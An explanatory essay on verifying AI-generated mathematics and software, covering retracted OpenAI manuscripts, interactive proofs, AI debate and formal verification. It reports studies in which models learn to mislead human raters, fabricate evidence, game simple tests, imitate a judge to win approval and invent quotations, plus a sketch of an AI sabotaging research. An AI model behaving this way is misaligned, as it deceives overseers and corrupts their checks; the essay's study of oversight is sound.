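OpenAI's entry shows how experts' judgements can change. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company believed six of its ten proofs were probably correct. By 20 February it believed this of only five. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company first believed its proof of problem 2, then changed its mind after reading the official solutions and comments from other mathematicians. OpenAI had consulted experts, and for some problems people had picked the best of several attempts. Picking the most convincing attempt helps if the reader can tell good proofs from bad ones, but otherwise it selects for proofs whose errors are hard to see.

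How far one can trust a referee's approval also depends on how many of the submissions are wrong. Let w be the share of wrong proofs among all submissions, m the chance that a referee accepts a wrong proof, and a the chance that a referee accepts a correct one. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is then

wm / (wm + (1 − w)a).

Suppose a referee accepts 20 per cent of wrong proofs (m) and 95 per cent of correct ones (a). If one submission in ten is wrong, about 2 per cent of the accepted proofs are wrong. If eight in ten are wrong, as in the First Proof team's own trials, the share rises to 46 per cent, although the referee is just as careful.

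Models have improved a great deal since February, and the error rate in OpenAI's October release was probably much lower. The three manuscripts that the company withdrew all failed because of one sign error. Retraction Watch reports that it invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, and that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny, corrects errors promptly, and withdraws papers it can't repair.

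The three withdrawals are 0.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts. This is a lower limit on the share with serious errors, since most of the manuscripts had been public for less than a day and few people can have read them closely. The withdrawals also show how one error can spread when an AI system bases later papers on an earlier one that nobody has checked.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that human raters would prefer, which can teach it to write answers that people wrongly approve. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after this training, allowing three to ten minutes for each. The answers were computer programs or responses to questions about a long text.

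After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had told it to deceive, the trained model had learned to invent or select evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but failed others. If training had a similar effect on proofs and doubled m in the example above to 40 per cent, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong would rise from 46 to 63 per cent.

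The models in that experiment were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures don't apply to a referee who has a month to check a proof. But the problem has since appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas, which it partly attributed to giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

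In mathematics the same tendency can lead a model to "prove" whatever it is asked to. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues tested this in *BrokenMath* (2025) by altering competition theorems to make them false. The best model they tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement in 29 per cent of cases. An expert who expects such a statement to be true may not look for the error in its proof.

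People who grade AI proofs carefully do fairly well, at least at competition level. For the *Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck and colleagues had people with mathematical olympiad experience grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. There is no comparable figure for research proofs, where graders can't compare an answer with a known solution.

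### Can AI find the errors instead?

On the same collection of proofs, the best AI grader of mid-2025 matched the human verdict about 85 per cent of the time. That was a large improvement on March 2025, when Petrov and colleagues reported in *Proof or Bluff?* that AI graders gave wrong olympiad proofs up to 20 times the marks human experts gave them.

Guijin Son and colleagues tested AI models on 83 published papers in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). The papers had 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of them. Only 6 per cent of the errors it reported matched a known one, and the rest were false alarms, apart from any real errors that nobody had recorded.

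By the end of that year the results looked very different. Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes they reviewed, or 83 per cent. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Bianchi's team counted any objective mistake, including minor ones in formulas and tables, while Son's looked for specific serious errors. The 83 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many mistakes the system missed.

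False alarms matter because people have to check each one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a model trained to grade proofs could give a bad proof the right low mark but cite an error that wasn't there. The researchers trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real.

The most prominent test so far came a few hours after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had worked on for 12 years without AI. In it, Masullo claimed to prove a version of the hypothesis that covers more functions than Alpöge's. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been looking closely at the argument for months and that "it is so far looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to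 spend a year at Stanford polishing it.

According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Vakil said these problems would have to be resolved before the proof could be accepted (IANS, 2026).

Conrad had given Masullo extensive feedback, which Masullo was still working into the text, and 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that both men knew the draft still had some gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that by Masullo's own account the manuscript is far from ready. Some of the problems that readers reported may have been among those gaps, so the episode doesn't show that AI found in eight hours what an expert had missed for months. It does show how fast AI review can be. No group of human referees could have read 940 pages of new number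 theory in an afternoon, and within a day readers had specific objections for Masullo to answer. But even if the models had found no problems, the proof could still have been wrong.

### Whose idea was it?

Experts also notice problems that proof checkers do not test for, such as a failure to credit the people who thought of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by its model Astra. According to the company's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results. Formalising a result does not check whether its manuscript gives proper credit.

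One of the ten results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a central argument in it from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator. The manuscript presented the argument as original. Miller told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research and that the pattern looked "completely systematic" to him.

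Another result showed that some groups can't be approximated in a certain way by simpler groups. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned until he read the paper as he would read one by a person. He and his colleagues then traced its key step to ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the argument creative. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the manuscript. He blamed the company's publicity, in which OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

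OpenAI changed that wording. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. This doesn't directly answer Miller's charge, which was about credit rather than correctness. Miller's case is stronger than the other one, in which critics complained mainly about a press release, but neither case affects whether the theorems are true.

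A similar problem had arisen in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, as Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, and the executive deleted the post. People had mistaken a useful literature search for a discovery. The same difficulty arose on a smaller scale in First Proof, where one of the two problems that the organisers' AI models solved turned out to have a nearly identical proof in print, which the experts who set the problem hadn't known about.

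Sometimes the literature can't settle the question. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked privately with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow for about a year when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. He says he contacted the company on 3 September after hearing that it had learned of their progress. OpenAI says its agents started on 1 September, after rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and reached their result on 5 September, the day before Buckmaster spoke with its researchers. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets out both accounts, which differ on what was said in private. A referee with only the manuscript and the Lean code could not decide between them.

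### More proofs than readers

If one specialist needed a week to read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 14 years of full-time work. Most specialists could judge only the few in their own field. The manuscripts took far less effort to produce. The search for the ten August results used about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices, and the paper ran to nearly 250 pages.

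An independent group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI objected to the October release on these grounds. Its statement, which Tao shared, said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power. It also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Others may reasonably prefer to have the results, and nobody is obliged to referee a paper on a public website. But anyone who wants to build on a result has to find out whether it is right. If it has no Lean code, they have to read the proof or pay for enough computing to have it formalised.

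Readers' attention also goes mostly to famous problems. Experts soon worked through the proof that OpenAI released in October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled it out from other recent AI proofs for that reason. A lemma in an obscure field may go unchecked until somebody needs it. Even a lemma that people are using can go uncorrected for years, as Voevodsky's did.

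## Can a weaker judge check a stronger prover by asking questions?

Someone who has no time to read a whole result can sometimes check it with a few random questions. Suppose a customer pays a company to multiply two large square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B. The company returns a matrix C. The customer wants to know whether AB = C but has no computer powerful enough to repeat the multiplication. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheap test:

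1. Choose a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept C if the two results are equal, and otherwise reject it.

A correct product always passes. To see why a wrong one often fails, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't 0, say dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is

dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ.

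If all the random entries except rⱼ are fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by dᵢⱼ, so the sum can be 0 for at most one of the two values. C passes only if every entry of Dr is 0, so a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If the customer chooses a new random r each time, a wrong product passes all twenty of twenty rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

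For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The product has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose the company returns 5 in place of the 3. With r = (1, 0), both sides come to (2, 4) and the mistake goes unnoticed. With r = (0, 1), they come to (1, 3) and (1, 5), which reveals the mistake.

If a step is one multiplication and one addition, the schoolbook method takes n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices, or a trillion when n = 10,000. A round of Freivalds' test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3n² steps, or 300 million. Twenty rounds take 6 billion steps, about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook method.

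The limit of one in a million applies to every wrong C, even one designed to deceive the customer, as long as the company can't predict r. If it could, it might change C only in columns where r is 0. Bugs in a proof checker have no such limit, because a determined search may find a forgery that passes every time. A customer who expects a million dishonest attempts can run twenty more rounds, which reduces each attempt's chance of passing to about one in a trillion.

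### Proofs in the form of a conversation

A certificate is like a book, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, because the reader can't ask it anything. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier can ask questions. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. The verifier has limited computing power and can make random choices. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

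- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability.

A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. The relabelling is then a short certificate. The claim that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is about all possible relabellings, and for 100 points there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ of them. A verifier can check this claim without trying any:

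1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A dishonest prover therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering twenty questions correctly. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls this a "private-coin" proof because the verifier must keep its coin flips secret. Correct answers convince the verifier that the graphs differ without revealing how they differ.

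### How much a verifier can check

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. In 1992 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lance Fortnow and three colleagues, proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the algorithm takes. It includes all of NP, and also questions such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex.

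Their method can be applied to the colouring problem whose only known certificate of impossibility takes up 200 terabytes. Let xₐ be 1 if the number a is red and 0 if it is blue. For each triple with a² + b² = c², the expression

1 − xₐ·x_b·x_c − (1 − xₐ)(1 − x_b)(1 − x_c)

is 0 if all three numbers have the same colour and 1 if they don't. Multiplying these expressions together for all triples gives a polynomial g, which equals 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for any other. Adding up g over all colourings counts the valid ones. The prover claims that the total is 0.

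1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(x₁), which should be the sum of g over all values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0.
3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from a huge range. The prover now has to justify the value g₁(r₁) in the same way, with x₁ fixed at r₁, and then continue through the other variables.
4. Once every variable has a random value, the verifier computes g at that one point and compares.

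If a valid colouring exists, the true g₁ would fail the check in step 2, so a dishonest prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. A random r₁ will almost certainly miss those points, which leaves the prover with another false value to defend. This continues until the last value, which the verifier can check alone. (All the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a very large prime, so that the numbers stay manageable.)

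The verifier asks at most 7,825 questions and never reads the 200-terabyte proof. But an honest prover has to compute sums over as many as 2⁷⁸²⁴ colourings, which no computer could do by brute force. Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which AI systems don't have.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier becomes convinced that the claim is true and provably learns nothing else. Suppose a prover knows a relabelling that turns graph G into graph H and wants to keep it secret:

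1. The prover relabels G at random and sends the result, K.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks for either the relabelling that turns G into K or the one that turns H into K.
3. The prover supplies it.

If G and H were not isomorphic, K could match only one of them, so a dishonest prover would fail at least half the time. The verifier sees only a randomly shuffled copy of G or H and how it was shuffled. Anyone could produce the same thing alone by flipping the coin first and then shuffling the chosen graph. The conversation therefore doesn't let the verifier work out anything it couldn't have worked out alone.

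Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. One such problem is whether a formal statement has a proof of a given length that Lean's kernel accepts within a given number of steps. In principle, Alpöge could have convinced everyone that he had a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without showing them any of it, which would have left mathematicians with no chance to understand the proof.

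All of these methods need an exactly stated claim. Soundness limits the chance that a verifier accepts a false claim, so it has no meaning unless the claim is definitely true or false. The claims above about matrices, graphs and polynomials are exact enough, but a claim like "this plan is wise" is not.

### Debate between two AI systems

People also want to check long arguments in ordinary language. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes doing this by training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the opposing system can win by pointing it out.

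In theory, a judge can settle any question in PSPACE by following a debate in which both sides play perfectly, but only questions in NP by reading a single written argument. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

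In theory the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a form of cross-examination. A debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long computation. The opponent, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then its result and its inputs. If each step is a simple logical operation on two bits and there are s steps, the judge needs at most

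log₂ s + 3

bits. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits. A proof assistant's kernel would check every step, but here the judge checks just one and relies on Bob to choose the right one.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number x that is the product of two huge primes. Fast tests can show that x is composite without finding its factors, just as Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is composite without factoring it. Alice claims that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false for some range but would have to factor x to find out which. If he guesses wrong, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and Alice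 wins.

This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the example, Bob could still win by explaining the fast test to the judge. Harder cases came up in 2020, when Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The judge could not easily tell this from a long honest argument, since a dishonest opponent can also insist that an honest argument has a mistake somewhere.

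One reply is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side can win in polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But each debater has to supply a complete argument that a person could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

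The 2025 paper proposes a solution in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, nobody knows which, and Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice uses the same trick on that subclaim, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to the error in Bob's estimate, so the trick earns her very little.

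Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice on average with a comparable amount of computing, provided each claim splits into only a few subclaims. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to the subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4.

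Mathematical proofs are much less stable. If a proof depends on all q of its steps, then ρ = q, because an error in any one step breaks it. The method takes less effort than reading the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence better than it suits proofs. It is also conservative, since an unstable argument loses even if it is correct.

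The original version of this paper had an error in its main theorem because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether AI systems would learn to play this game honestly by training two copies of a small language model on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that were uninformative or that exploited weaknesses in the model playing Bob, rather than becoming truthful. Guan and Hou argue that small scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their model had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than current systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about what stronger models would do.

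### Do debates help human judges?

The theorems assume that the judge carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest AI model may fail to answer a fair question adequately. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well debate works with real judges.

The largest recent experiment, reported by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to answer questions about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite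 statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time. The experiment also used AI models as judges.

| Judge | Exchange | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
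| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The individual judges improved after a debate by more than chance would easily explain. They had started below 50 per cent because the study was designed so that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges answered correctly, but people who were only guessing could fairly easily do as well.

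Adding judges is much less effective than adding rounds to Freivalds' test. If each judge were right 57.6 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote would need about 230 judges to be right 99 per cent of the time. Seven rounds of Freivalds' test do as well. Judges who read the same debate also aren't independent. If a false argument persuades most people, a larger panel will be more likely to choose it. Carro and colleagues found that letting human judges discuss the debate before giving their final answer made almost no difference.

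Style affects judges as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to persuade readers. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

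The figure probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the other side's speeches were unchanged from the plain version of the debate, so no opponent could point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, but a model trained against human judges would also keep whatever works, and it could try far more than four techniques.

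Most earlier experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could quote from it, while the judge hadn't seen it. Debate helped in several such studies, though not in the first ones, where the debates were short. When judges could see all the evidence, the benefit was smaller or disappeared. Some of the early success therefore came from debaters finding the right passage, which is useful but different from helping a judge follow a difficult argument. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a consultancy experiment with AI models in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

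### When a weaker model is the judge

A company that trains a model on millions of answers can't ask a person to judge each one, so AI judges matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge could see the whole problem. The comparison condition had no critic.

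For three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. One of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. For the remaining two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the judges tended to summarise what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

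A single critique helped almost as much as several rounds of argument. For AI-written proofs that have no Lean code, this suggests the low-effort procedure of asking an independent model for one specific objection and then checking that objection. The explanation of when critics help is still tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

Very weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step and present a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3 per cent with the weakest judge but made them slightly worse with stronger ones. The risk is that two models that share a mistake, or a reason to deceive, will also reach a consensus.

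### Training against a judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly once a model has trained to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but didn't use them for this training.

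When the judge saw only the model's solution, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3 per cent.

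The stability matters more than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had begun to fall or when to stop training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations, although a rebuttal from the solver partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The judge assessed only the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning became more reliable.

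Even good results of this kind would not show that a system that wins debates is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. To argue that debate training makes this system safe, the company would have to show that the system debates well, that debating well makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

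### Models that make their answers checkable

Researchers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained two provers to write solutions the verifier would accept, a "helpful" one that wrote correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that wrote incorrect ones. As training continued, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

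A model that has to be both correct and easy to check may solve fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having a solver find the answer and a separate translator turn the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that if the training game reaches an equilibrium, the translator's output is both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution, but it doesn't prove that training will always reach an equilibrium.

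Neither method guarantees that any particular answer is correct. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed "self-proving" models, which have to convince a fixed verifier of each answer separately. Their test case was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a model can prove it by adding that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

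Training affects only how often the model succeeds in proving its answers. If a proof fails, the user has no verified answer, but an answer that passes the verifier is correct however the model found it. An AI system that must supply a Lean proof with every theorem works the same way, with Lean's kernel as the fixed verifier.

Somebody has to design such a verifier for each kind of problem. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores verifiers that are trained models, which could extend the approach to problems nobody has written a check for. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including one that has learned the verifier's weaknesses, so rejecting nearly every wrong answer in tests doesn't establish that a trained verifier is sound.

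## What does a proof about software or hardware leave unproved?

An AI system can deliver a program with a formal proof that the program meets its specification. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the person who ordered the program should in principle need to read only the specification.

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order:

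out₁ ≤ out₂ ≤ … ≤ outₙ.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. So the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. It has to count repeats too, or a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The corrected version has two parts:

- No item in the output is larger than the item after it.
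- Every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

For any input, only one list satisfies both conditions. The smallest number has to come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. If a sound checker accepts a proof that a program always finishes and meets this specification, the program returns that list for every input. A customer can rely on this without reading the code, however long it is.

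The specification still allows a program that takes a week to sort a short list, or that secretly sends the list to someone else. Some proofs show only that the answer is right *if* the program finishes, so a program that runs forever would pass.

### Deduction, bounded search and comparison

Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. To prove it correct by deduction, people use a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every round. Here the invariant is that after i rounds the first i items are in order and the whole list still contains the items it started with. This is true at the start, when i = 0, and each round preserves it. After n rounds, where n is the length of the list, the whole list is in order and contains its original items, which is what the specification requires. The program must also finish, and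 it does because the number of unsorted items falls by one each round. The argument works for lists of every length.

In Dafny, a programming language built for this kind of proof, programmers write invariants next to the code, and a solver tries to complete the rest of the proof. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that most developers have never learned to write such annotations, and presents a tool that uses a language model to add them to Dafny programs.

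Bounded model checking needs no invariant. The checker writes out each loop a fixed number of times, then combines the program and the negation of the specification into a logical formula. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe an input on which the program fails, and if it proves there are none, the program has no error within the bound. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, combined one such checker, ESBMC, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that people could state requirements in ordinary language.

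A check that finds no error up to size n covers every case up to that size but none larger. If a checker finds no error for lists of up to eight 32-bit numbers, the result covers all 2²⁵⁶ lists of length eight and every shorter one, which testing could never do, but it doesn't cover lists of nine or more. Many bugs show up in small cases, but some appear only in large ones. Java's standard library used to search a sorted list by repeatedly computing the midpoint of two positions as (low + high)/2. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed 2³¹ − 1, the largest value its variable could hold, and wrap round to a negative number. A check of all lists up to a million items would have found no error. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the Java code, reported in 2006 that the bug had been there for about nine years. He had taken the method from a book in which Jon Bentley proved it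 correct, but Bentley's proof assumed that numbers could grow without limit.

Engineers can avoid writing a full specification if they already have a circuit they trust, because they can check a new circuit against it. For example, they might replace (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which needs three logic gates, with a AND (b OR c), which needs two. An equivalence checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and combines their outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when they differ. A solver then either finds an input that produces 1 or proves that none exists. Engineers could test all eight inputs in this example, but a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to test one by one.

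Proving that a new version is equivalent to the original suits AI-produced designs well, since nobody needs to know how the new version works. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Such a proof doesn't show that the original is correct, so any mistake that remains in the original is also in the new version.

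### Proofs for 123 libraries

For a long time, few people could afford to verify real software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. The work built on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had small test programs that pass such inputs to each library. Claude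 proved a property of 239 of them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition that the developers wrote into the code and expected always to hold. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

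The property doesn't require the output to be correct, so an image library that decoded every picture as a black rectangle would satisfy it. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the test programs use, on a modelled processor and operating system. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs don't cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading other code while the program runs) or hardware faults.

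Even this limited property was worth proving, including for users who never look at the proof. OpenNET reports that while trying to prove it, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A buffer overflow makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of the computer.

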